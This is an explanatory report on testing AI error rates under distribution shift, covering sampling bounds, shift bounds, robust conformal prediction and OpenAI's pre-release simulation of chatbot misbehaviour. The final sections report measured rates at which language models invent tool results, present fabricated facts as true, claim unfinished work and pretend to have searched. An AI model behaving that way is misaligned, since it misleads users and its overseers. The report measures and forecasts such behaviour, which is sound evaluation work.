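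A customer who tolerates errors in 25% of poor-light images also needs more evidence, because the one-sided 95% upper limit for poor light is about 26%. As in testing before release, it would take about 250 poor-light images to bring the limit below 25%, and a random sample would need more than 800 service images to include that many. If staff can identify poor-light images before anyone verifies the answers, they can choose 250 of them at random and skip most of the others. To calculate the overall error rate, they should then weight each condition's error rate by its share of service images.

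The reviewers should record the light before they know whether the system was right. Otherwise, they may be more likely to call the light poor when they see an error. If they moved ten of the good-light errors into the poor-light group, the error rates would appear to be 1.9% in good light and 25% in poor light, and both predictions would look wrong.

The cause may also be something other than light. Dirty lenses, for example, would raise the error rate above the prediction even in good light. It therefore makes sense to record several plausible causes at the start, such as the camera, the supplier and the state of the lens. But each extra division leaves fewer cases per group, and if 20 irrelevant conditions are compared at the 5% level, on average one will look important by chance.

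For clinical systems, Dolin and colleagues propose testing first whether the data have changed, and then whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful margin. If performance has fallen that far, staff identify the affected patients and collect more labels from them. Dolin and colleagues consider identifying those patients an open problem. When nobody knows which condition matters, regularly labelling a small random sample is probably better than waiting for the inputs to change, because the correct answers can change while the inputs look the same.

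### Dividing a fall in performance between causes

Two kinds of light are easy to tabulate, but a model that uses 50 facts about each person has far too many combinations of inputs to list in a table. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a fall in performance into the part due to a changed mix of inputs and the part due to a changed relation between inputs and correct answers. The method needs labelled cases from service, but far fewer than training a new model would.

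They compare error rates on a shared mix $S$, which gives most weight to inputs that are common both in the tests and in service. If $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ are the error rates for input $x$ in the tests and in service, the change in the average is

$$R_Q-R_P=\big(E_S[r_P]-E_P[r_P]\big)+E_S[r_Q-r_P]+\big(E_Q[r_Q]-E_S[r_Q]\big),$$

where $E_S$ means an average over the shared mix, and $E_P$ and $E_Q$ mean averages over the test and service mixes. The middle term compares error rates on the same inputs, so it measures the changed relation. The outer terms measure the changed mix. The left one is large when hard inputs from the tests have become more common, and the right one is large when the system does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the tests.

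For the image-reading system, the shared mix is 84% good light and 16% poor light, and the predicted error rates average 7.4% over it. The increase from 6.5% to 9.5% divides into 0.9 points for the left term, 0 for the middle and 2.1 for the right. If the mix had stayed the same and the error rate in good light had risen to 8.3%, the middle term would account for all three points. In practice, the analyst gets the weights from a classifier, as in importance weighting.

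The result depends on which inputs were recorded. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, but withheld education from it. The model was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed much of the fall to a changed relation between the inputs and employment. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on the West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. As with the clinic that didn't record age, much of what looked like a changed relation was a change in the distribution of an unrecorded variable. Failing to record light could mislead the method in the same way.

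Dividing the change in the mix into two terms can help in choosing a remedy. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under did badly on the general population, mostly because it had no training data on older people, and the researchers had to collect new data. Another model's training data included too few older people, but enough that reweighting the existing data raised its accuracy from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues caution that the exact division can be arbitrary.

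An analyst also has to decide in advance which causes to consider. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) gives an example in which two different changes in the data produce exactly the same change in a simple model's performance.

### Which kind of change is more common

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to five datasets from US census and traffic records. They found 169 pairs of training and target data in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. The paper attributes 80% of these falls mainly to a changed relation between inputs and labels, though another passage reports that such a change accounted for more than half of the fall in 87% of pairs.

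Missing variables probably explain many of these results. A model that predicted Californians' incomes was about 10 points less accurate in Puerto Rico, and the researchers attributed 89% of the fall to a changed relation between the model's inputs and income. Adding a variable for how well people spoke English reduced the fall to about two points. An operator who sees a changed relation in such data should therefore look for an unrecorded condition before concluding that the relation itself is different in the new place.

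Most of the comparisons were between places, but an operator usually monitors one service over time. In a comparison of health-insurance data from 2010 and 2017, accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and the changed relation accounted for only 13% of the drop. One comparison is weak evidence about changes over time in general, but it is a reason not to apply the 80% figure to every released system.

Liu and colleagues argue that the relation between inputs and labels is less likely to change for images than for tables, because an image usually contains most of the information needed to label it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) makes the same distinction. Cai and colleagues found that changes in the mix of image features accounted for most of the fall in accuracy of an ordinary classifier of satellite photographs, which fits this view. A changed mix is therefore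 a reasonable first guess for the image-reading system, but the new alloy is the sort of exception that only labels can reveal.

Liu and colleagues also suggest where to collect more labels. They trained one model on each place's data and used a small decision tree to find the people for whom the two models' predictions differed most. For California and Puerto Rico, these people included college-educated women over 30 who worked roughly full-time in fields such as management and finance. An operator with a few hundred labels could use the same approach to choose a group to check more closely, then draw a new random sample from that group to confirm the result.

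### Rare failures

A random sample of 470 cases reveals very little about failures that happen once in 10,000 cases. If the reviewers find none, the earlier formula for the 95% upper limit $u$ reduces to

$$(1-u)^n=0.05,\qquad u\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 470 cases fails, the reviewers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about 0.64%, or 64 in 10,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no more than 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 cases without a failure.

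Even a system that meets the requirement may not pass this check. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, it has about a 74% chance. One failure in the sample raises the upper limit to about $4.7/n$, so the reviewers would need about 47,000 cases to support the same claim. The calculation assumes that they recognise every failure. If they miss half of them, the limit after a sample with no recorded failures doubles to $6/n$.

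Checking every output that an automated grader flags will find failures sooner, but the $3/n$ limit still applies to the outputs it doesn't flag. Developers who can't afford tens of thousands of labels may instead extrapolate from more common behaviour, as OpenAI does in the forecasts described in a later section.

A sample with no failures also puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the mix of cases it came from. If 300 of the 30,000 images were taken in fog, the upper limit on the failure rate in fog is 1%, a hundred times the overall limit. A customer who works mostly in fog would need a separate sample of fog images.

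## Bounding the effect of a shift that was not measured

Suppose the operator knows that 9.5% of the image-reading system's outputs were wrong, but deleted the images before anyone recorded how many were taken in poor light. The operator can still calculate how much more common poor light would need to have been for the developer's predictions to be right.

### The break-even value

The calculation uses a shift bound, Γ, which is an assumed upper limit on how many times more common any condition is in service than in the tests. Poor light made up 10% of the tests, so if Γ is 2, it can make up at most 20% of service cases. The predicted error rates then give an average of at most 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. The observed 9.5% is higher, so at least one predicted rate must be wrong for current service. If Γ is 3, poor light can reach 30% and the average can reach 9.5%, so the envelope survives.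 For any Γ from 1 to 10, the highest possible average is

$$R_{\max}(\Gamma)=5\%+1.5\%\times\Gamma.$$

The break-even value, the smallest Γ at which the predictions fit the observed average, is 3 here. The operator can report that the predicted error rates can be right only if poor light was at least three times as common in service as in the tests.

A bound also makes the envelope easier to refute. With Γ = 2, only averages from 5% to 8% fit the predictions, compared with 5% to 20% when the mix has no limit.

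These figures treat the 9.5% as exact. If it came from 470 reviewed outputs, the confidence interval of roughly 7% to 12% would give break-even values from about 1.3 to 4.7, and the operator couldn't yet reject the envelope at Γ = 2. Distinguishing 9.5% from 8% takes about 2,100 reviewed outputs. The predicted rates are uncertain too. If the true rates under test conditions were 6% and 22%, the break-even value would be about 2.2, and a few hundred trials of each could easily miss this.

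### Worst-case error before release

A developer can do the same calculation before release by replacing the observed error rate with the highest average error rate the customer will accept. If that limit is 10%, the system is good enough until poor light becomes about 3.3 times as common as in the tests.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, express the bound as a share of the test cases, α, which equals 1/Γ. They find the group with the highest average error among all groups that make up at least that share. When α is 0.5, the worst group contains all the poor-light images (10% of the tests) and good-light images making up another 40%. Its average error rate is 8%, the same as for Γ = 2. They call the smallest α at which the worst group's error is still acceptable a certificate of robustness. For the customer who accepts a 10% error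 rate, it is 0.3.

The worst group is obvious when there are only two kinds of light, but it is harder to find when several conditions combine. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Li and colleagues found that a model's errors varied significantly between combinations of age and race, in ways that were not apparent from either alone. Some combinations contain too few people for a reliable error rate, so the researchers train a second model to predict the error from the chosen conditions, average the highest predicted errors, and correct for the second model's mistakes.

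### Ways of measuring the distance

The general problem is to find the highest average error among all service distributions within some distance $\rho$ of the test distribution:

$$\max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\sum_c Q(c)\,r(c).$$

The shift bound Γ limits the density ratio, $Q(c)/P(c)$, in every condition. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, which is the share of cases that would have to move from one condition to another. If poor light rises from 10% to 30%, the total variation is 20 percentage points. An f-divergence averages some penalty $f$ on the density ratio:

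$$D_f(Q,P)=\sum_c P(c)\,f\!\left(\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}\right).$$

The chi-squared distance uses the penalty $(t-1)^2$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence uses $t\log t$. Both give a smaller penalty to a large ratio in a rare condition than in a common one. Total variation also fits this formula, with the penalty $|t-1|/2$.

When only the mix of light can change, the choice of distance hardly matters, because the developer can set the limit on each distance to allow exactly 20% poor light and a worst average error rate of 8%. The choice matters much more when the bound applies to individual cases. Suppose the system made errors on 65 of 1,000 test images. With Γ = 2, each of those 65 images could be twice as common in service, whatever its lighting, so the error rate could double from 6.5% to 13%.

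The table compares the distances. Each limit in the second column allows 20% poor light. The third column gives the worst error rate under the same limits when individual cases can be reweighted. The last two columns give the distance needed to explain an observed error rate of 9.5%.

| Distance | Limit that allows 20% poor light | Worst error, reweighting individual cases | Break-even value, reweighting light only | Break-even value, reweighting individual cases |
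|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 2 | 13% | 3 | 1.46 |
| Chi-squared | 0.11 | 14.7% | 0.44 | 0.015 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.044 | 15% | 0.15 | 0.0065 |
| Total variation | 10 points | 16.5% | 20 points | 3 points |

Reweighting individual cases allows for conditions that nobody recorded. If some test images came from dirty lenses, a case-level bound of 2 covers a doubling of their share, whereas a bound on light alone does not. But the test is much weaker, because an unknown condition that made errors 1.46 times as common would be enough to explain the 9.5%. Li and colleagues' method lets the developer choose a test between these two by naming the conditions whose mix can change.

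A limit on the density ratio cannot cover a kind of case that never occurred in the tests, because any multiple of zero is zero. With the new alloy described earlier, 3% of parts have faint lines that are now cracks, and the tests contained no such parts. A total-variation limit of 3 percentage points covers this change because it allows 3% of cases to be replaced by cases of any kind. The break-even density ratio of 1.46 would be misleading here, because it is the smallest shift that could explain the result, and the actual shift may be far larger.

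All of these distances can also exaggerate a harmless change. If a software update made every image slightly brighter, no service image would exactly match a test image, and the total variation would be at its maximum even if the system gave the same answers as before. Wasserstein distances avoid this by measuring how far the data have moved. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes a combined measure, the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows every value to move a little and a limited share to move anywhere.

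### Robust conformal prediction

A bound on the shift can also restore a guarantee of coverage for prediction sets, the lists of plausible answers described earlier.

Developers usually choose the length of the lists by conformal prediction, which *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains for engineers. The developer takes, say, 1,000 labelled cases not used in training and scores how badly the correct answer fits each one. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 901st smallest score, and each new list includes every answer that scores no higher. If the new case comes from the same source as the 1,000, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the list includes that answer with a probability of at least 90%.

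A shift can make badly fitting cases more common. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, allow for this by aiming for higher coverage on the original data. They prove that the right level depends only on the target and the limit on the shift, which makes it easy to calculate. If no case can become more than twice as common, for example, the lists can miss the correct answer at most twice as often. A developer who wants 90% coverage in service should therefore aim for 95% and use the 951st score. For a chi-squared limit $\rho$, the developer has to find the level $\beta$ at which

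$$\beta-\sqrt{\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}=0.9.$$

With $\rho$ = 0.11, the level is about 96.3%.

When a shift is measured by total variation, coverage can fall by up to the size of the shift. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this for its own application. Aiming for 95% coverage therefore guarantees 90% after a shift of 5 percentage points. To guarantee 90% after a shift of 10 points, the developer would have to aim for 100%, which only a list of every possible answer is sure to achieve.

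If the shift exceeds the limit, the guarantee weakens gradually. Lists calibrated for Γ = 2 would contain the correct answer at least 85% of the time if the true ratio were 3. However, detecting that the shift had passed the limit would require labels from service.

Actual coverage is often better than the guarantee, because few shifts are as harmful as the worst one of the same size. Cauchois and colleagues simulated shifts in nine datasets with a chi-squared limit of 0.01. On five of the datasets, average coverage stayed above the 95% target even though the shifts measured between 0.02 and 3.65.

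They also tested image classifiers on new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which other researchers had built by closely following the original procedures. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 88% coverage instead of 95% on the new CIFAR-10, and 80% instead of 90% on the new ImageNet. The robust lists had higher coverage on both and were not much longer.

*C-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar check on a language model calibrated on school mathematics problems and tested on graduate-level science questions. Coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum, but this is only weak evidence that the bound is useful, because the two sets of questions have so little in common that the minimum could be close to zero.

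*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) argues that a single limit on the whole shift is wasteful, and that treating changes in the inputs separately from changes in the correct answers gives shorter lists for the same guarantee. The break-even value can be refined the same way. If the operator had kept the images and found that 15% were dark, the forecast would rise to 7.25%, and errors would have to be 1.31 times as common as forecast, instead of 1.46 times, to explain the remaining gap.

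### Model invalidation in control engineering

Control engineers had developed the reasoning behind the break-even value by the early 1990s. Smith and Doyle (1989), in *Model Invalidation*, asked whether a model with limited noise and errors in its equations could have produced a given set of measurements. If no permitted combination could have, the data invalidate the model.

Suppose a model predicts that a motor will turn at 2 revolutions per second for each volt, with an error of up to 10% in this response and a reading error of up to 0.5 revolutions per second. At 10 volts, the reading could be anywhere from 17.5 to 22.5, so a reading of 23 invalidates the model. If the engineer had allowed a reading error of up to 1.5, the same reading would have been acceptable. Likewise, an observed error rate of 9.5% refutes the envelope at Γ = 2 but not at Γ = 3.

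Smith and Doyle (1992) point out in *Model Validation*, the fuller version of their work, that an engineer can attribute the whole discrepancy either to noise or to errors in the model, much as the 9.5% can be interpreted in two ways. The motor's extra 3 revolutions per second could be noise, or the response could be 15% stronger than predicted. Another experiment, at 20 volts, can help distinguish these explanations, because the stronger response would give 46 revolutions per second, while the same noise would give 43.

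Smith and Doyle conclude that "it is never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it", because a later experiment could always contradict it. Smith and Dullerud, in *Nonlinear Functional Characterizations of Uncertainty in Model Validation*, say that data which fit a model corroborate it. They regard this as a weaker claim than invalidation, partly because the noise and errors that make the model fit need not be the ones that occurred. Likewise, if an operator accepts Γ = 3, the predictions could be right, but the calculation provides no evidence that 30% of the images were dark.

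The search for a permitted explanation looks endless, since an unmodelled component could behave in infinitely many ways. Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994), in *A time-domain approach to model validation*, showed how to reduce it to problems that a computer can solve. Take a component that responds linearly, possibly in a way that changes over time, and can amplify its input by a factor of at most $\gamma$. As Smith and Dullerud explain the result, such a component could have turned the inputs $z$ into the outputs $v$ exactly when, at every time $i$,

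$$\sum_{t\le i}v_t^2\;\le\;\gamma^2\sum_{t\le i}z_t^2.$$

If the inputs are 1 and 1, the outputs are 0.5 and 1.5, and $\gamma$ is 1, the condition holds at the first step (0.25 against 1) but fails at the second (2.5 against 2), so no component of this kind could have produced those outputs. The smallest $\gamma$ that would allow them is about 1.12, which is a break-even value for the component.

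Smith and Doyle also consider fixing the limit on the model's errors and finding the least noise that would explain the data. An operator can similarly divide a discrepancy between a change in the mix of conditions and errors in the predicted rates. If poor light can be at most twice as common as in the tests, the mix explains an average of up to 8%, so the predicted rates must be too low by at least 1.5 percentage points on average. If the mix hasn't changed, they must be too low by 3 points.

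Another use they suggest is fault detection. If the disturbance needed to explain the data grows slowly, the system may be wearing out, while a sudden jump suggests that something has broken. For the image-reading system, monthly error rates of 6.8%, 7.1% and 9.5% would give break-even values of 1.2, 1.4 and 3. The jump to 3 would be a reason to look for a cause, although the operator would have to allow for sampling error and the ordinary week-to-week variation described in a later section.

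*Disturbance Bounds for Signal Temporal Logic Task Satisfaction* (Akella and Ames, 2021) applies a related idea to testing controllers. It calculates how large a disturbance a controller can withstand, whereas testers usually have to specify the possible disturbances in advance. A Segway controller completed its task in 1,000 simulated trials with random disturbances below that limit.

### Choosing the bound

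The main objection to all these methods is that Γ is a guess. A developer defending the envelope can choose 4, a dissatisfied customer can choose 2, and both can cite the observed 9.5% as support. Cauchois and colleagues describe the right level of robustness as perhaps the most glaring question they leave open.

One way to choose Γ is to base it on past shifts. Suppose the developer has lighting records from 20 earlier customers, and poor light was at most 2.4 times as common for any of them as in the tests. If the new customer resembles a random draw from the same population, the chance that its increase will be larger than all 20 is 1 in 21, or about 5%. With only five earlier customers, the chance would be 1 in 6. With Γ = 2.4, the predicted rates allow an average error of at most 8.6%, so an observed 9.5% would be fairly strong evidence against them. Past months at one site can serve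 the same purpose, but neighbouring months tend to be alike, so 20 months usually contain less information than 20 sites. Neither kind of record helps much if the new customer works in an industry that none of the earlier customers worked in.

The re-created image collections provide a rough benchmark for case-level bounds. On the new CIFAR-10 images, the lists missed the correct answer 12% of the time instead of 5%, which means some cases must have become at least 2.4 times as common. On ImageNet the figure is 2. If careful attempts to repeat a test can produce shifts this large, the image-reading system's case-level break-even value of 1.46 is unremarkable. The 9.5% figure is then weak evidence against the envelope unless the operator can rule out causes other than light.

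A developer without records from other sites can look for variation within the test data. Cauchois and colleagues search for large groups of similar inputs in which coverage is worst, then choose a limit that would restore coverage there. They argue that future data could easily shift as much as existing data vary. This argument is sensible, but the search can't reveal the effect of anything that stayed fixed in the tests, such as a lens that was always clean.

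Li and colleagues suggest choosing α from the size of the smallest group that the system must serve well. In the warfarin data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of patients, which corresponds to Γ = 20. A limit that generous makes sense for protecting small groups, but it would be useless for testing the image-reading system's envelope because every service image could then be dark.

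Another reply is to report the break-even value and leave Γ unspecified. In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) do this for statistical findings in general. They find the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ that would overturn a finding and report $e^{-D}$, so a value near 1 means that a small shift would overturn it. They compare the method to sensitivity analysis in causal research, which calculates how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain away an effect. A separate version allows only one chosen variable to shift.

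For the forecast that errors will stay below 9.5%, the s-value is 0.86 if only the light can change and 0.99 if individual cases can be reweighted. Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but say that any threshold should depend on the shifts people expect. In this example, 0.6 corresponds to poor light in half of all images. The forecast would therefore count as unstable under the 0.6 threshold even for a customer who could never have poor light in more than 20% of images.

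Reporting the break-even value leaves someone who knows the site to judge whether a shift of that size is plausible. The operator should give both density ratios, 3 for light alone and 1.46 for any mixture of causes, because the larger figure alone would overstate the shift needed to reconcile the envelope with the observed performance. A customer who has recently added a night shift may find it believable that 30% of the images were dark, but one who photographs every part in a lit booth would have good reason to doubt the predicted error rates or look for a cause other than light.

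## Forecasting a language model's failure rates and checking them after release

A company replacing one chatbot with another has a record of what people asked the old one. This is better evidence of future use than the developer of the image-reading system had, since that developer had to guess what light its customers would work in. OpenAI uses such records to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares its forecasts with the rates measured after release.

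### Deployment simulation

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and a language model grades the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
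5. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model.

Let $r_c(X\to Y)$ be the share of replies that show misbehaviour $c$ when model $X$ answers conversations taken from model $Y$'s traffic, and let $r_c(X)$ be the rate when $X$ is in service. The forecast for GPT-5.4, which replaced GPT-5.2, is then

$$r_c(5.4\to5.2)\approx r_c(5.4).$$

The old model's traffic is the test distribution $P$, and the new model's traffic is the service distribution $Q$. A full capability envelope would need separate rates for conditions such as medical questions or long conversations, but each forecast is an average over all conversations. Errors in those separate rates could cancel out in the average.

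The simulation stops after one reply because the user's next message would depend on that reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excludes business accounts, the API, Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those.

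They tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine include claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done and inventing search results. Most are rare. The most common in GPT-5.4's traffic was presenting claims as true when the model's own reasoning indicates otherwise, which occurred in 322 of every 100,000 replies. The rarest occurred in about two. A random sample of 470 replies, which was enough to test the image-reading system's forecast, would contain one or two cases of the most common category and probably none of the rarest.

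### Accuracy of the forecasts

The table shows six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in service | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Presenting fabricated facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Help with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
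| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. It was forecast to become much rarer but became three times as common, which made the forecast 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method. The simulation was much more accurate for invented tool results, with a forecast within 5% of the actual rate, which had also tripled.

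Across 60 category-model pairs, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates was 0.91. This is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that gets their order roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

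A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about which misbehaviours will increase. The researchers therefore compared how well simulation and Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted the direction of change. Across three changes of model, the rates for the nine disallowed-content categories in the collection rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

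Three of the six failures for Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to the prompts, so the comparison was a tie. On the other ten large changes, simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. Simulation's advantage therefore comes partly from having enough material to detect a rare behaviour at all. For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, neither method did much better than chance, with simulation right on eight of 14 and Challenging Prompts on nine. A developer can't tell before release which changes will be large, so simulation's 92% accuracy on large changes overstates how much trust to put in any one prediction. Over all 27 changes, simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

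### The registered hypotheses

The researchers registered three hypotheses publicly. The main one was that simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than the assumption that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. They scored each forecast $p$ by how improbable it made the actual result, which was $K$ flagged replies out of $N$:

$$L(p)=-\frac{K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N}.$$

The data did not support the hypothesis. Simulation scored better (lower) in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, an average at least this favourable to simulation would occur about 66% of the time.

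This scoring rule gives common misbehaviours the most weight. The success on invented tool results and the failure on fabricated facts almost cancel, so calculator hacking is the largest remaining term. Without it, the old rates would have scored very slightly better, and the hypothesis would still have failed.

The old rates were hard to beat as forecasts because many rates barely changed between the two models. Simulation was closer to the truth than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. The simulation has its own biases, which hurt its forecasts most when the true rate has barely changed.

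The second hypothesis was that simulation would forecast rates better than Challenging Prompts. The researchers converted the Challenging Prompts results into rates by fitting a line for each category to the results of only three earlier models. Simulation did better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047).

The timing of the forecasts weakens this result. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The researchers later found two mistakes in the figures they had used for comparison, and correcting them made simulation look worse in both tests.

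| Forecasts | p-value against the old rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| 20 April, with corrected comparison figures | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release therefore didn't significantly outperform either alternative. The April forecasts are still a fair test of the improved method, since nobody had seen the outcomes, but they could not have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues say that the 0.047 should not count as confirmation.

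The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and the audit of 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations found none. The 0.003% limit is about seven times what the 3/*n* rule would give, because the researchers assumed that the audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds.

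The pre-release audit is meant to find problems that nobody has thought to track. Calculator hacking was one when it first appeared, in GPT-5.1. A retrospective simulation of that release revealed it, so the audit would have found it in time. This is encouraging, but it is a single example, and the behaviour was fairly common. It also shows that finding a misbehaviour is easier than forecasting its rate, since the 21-fold forecasting error was for the same behaviour about four months later.

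### A changed mix or an unfaithful environment

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can be wrong because people bring it different conversations from those they brought to GPT-5.2. It can also be wrong because GPT-5.4 answers the same conversation differently in the simulation and in ChatGPT, for instance if a search tool returns something else. After release, the researchers separated these causes by running the simulation again on GPT-5.4's own conversations:

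$$\frac{r_c(5.4\to5.2)}{r_c(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r_c(5.4\to5.2)}{r_c(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{changed mix}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r_c(5.4\to5.4)}{r_c(5.4)}}_{\text{unfaithful environment}}.$$

Suppose the forecast is 20 failures per 100,000 replies, the second simulation gives 30, and the rate in service is 60. The changed mix made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.5, and the environment made it too low by a factor of 2, for a total factor of 3. The errors can also cancel. If the second simulation gave 10 and the rate in service were 20, the forecast of 20 would match the rate in service, even though the changed mix made it too high by a factor of 2 and the environment made it too low by the same factor.

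For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfectly faithful environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the 21-fold error on calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. Calculator hacking may have been especially sensitive to this difference because it involves using a tool, which harassment does not require. Like the clean lenses in the image-reading system's tests, the environment was the same in every test but different in service, so simulating more conversations would not have helped.

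A developer can't decompose the forecast error exactly without the new model's traffic, but simulating the old model first can give some warning that the environment is unfaithful. The simulated rate of harassment for GPT-5.2 was about 38 per 100,000, while its rate in service was 56. If the developer assumes that the same bias applies to GPT-5.4 and corrects for it, the forecast rises from 37 to 54, much closer to the actual 63. But the bias evidently doesn't always carry over from one model to the next. For help with non-violent crime, the same correction lowers the forecast from 12 to 8, further from the actual rate of about 11.

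Tools are much harder to reproduce when a model works as an agent, editing files and sending requests over a network. A single task may involve hundreds of tool calls, each depending on what the earlier ones changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast.

The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. The simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls, and read-only versions of network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids.

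That is good evidence that the simulations look realistic to GPT-5.4, but the imitator was also GPT-5.4, and a different model might notice things that GPT-5.4 misses. The rates can still be inaccurate even if the simulations look realistic, since a change from 2 to 35 misbehaviours per 100,000 replies would hardly affect the judge's score. When GPT-5.4 was simulated on its own Codex traffic, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones, which is a more relevant check.

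### Rates that move within one deployment

An error rate measured over two weeks may not hold a month later, even if the model stays the same. The researchers tracked weekly rates for the three older models and found that, for the median category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than it changed from one model to the next. The largest changes, however, tended to come with a new model.

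Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made while the models were in service, including changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation). The study can't separate the effects of these changes from the effects of changes in what people asked.

Variation in failure rates over time still makes a single forecast harder to test. The check on GPT-5.4 covered days 7 to 21 after release, and a different two weeks might have made some forecasts look better and others worse. An operator who sees a sudden rise in a failure rate should compare it with the rate's normal range in past weeks.

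Drawing conversations from the most recent weeks may also help. The researchers used a long period to cover more kinds of conversation and smooth out seasonal changes, but they now think recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

### Checking the developer's figures

OpenAI made these forecasts, chose the conversations, and measured the outcomes with a grader built on its own model, GPT-5 Thinking. It registered the forecasts publicly, which made them harder to change unnoticed, and it reported two corrections that hurt its own method, which is a good sign. But nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement, because the conversations are private.

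When the same grader scores both the forecast and the outcome, some of its errors cancel, but others hide errors in the forecast. If the grader misses half of all failures in both places, the ratio of forecast to outcome is unaffected. But false alarms make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose the true failure rates are 5 per 100,000 in the simulation and 20 in service, and the grader also wrongly flags about 50 per 100,000 in both. The measured rates are then 55 and 70, so a fourfold error looks like a 1.3-fold one. The correction described earlier for an imperfect grader helps little in practice when failures are this rare.

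The grader also relies on reading the model's reasoning. It identifies misbehaviours such as presenting fabricated facts as true by checking whether the model's reasoning contradicts its answer. If future models reason less legibly or leave out important steps, the measured rate of misbehaviour could fall while the actual rate stayed the same.

In a companion post, OpenAI says that outside evaluators generally can't get evidence from real use, and considers whether public conversations could be used instead. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published. Three newer models each wrote the last reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

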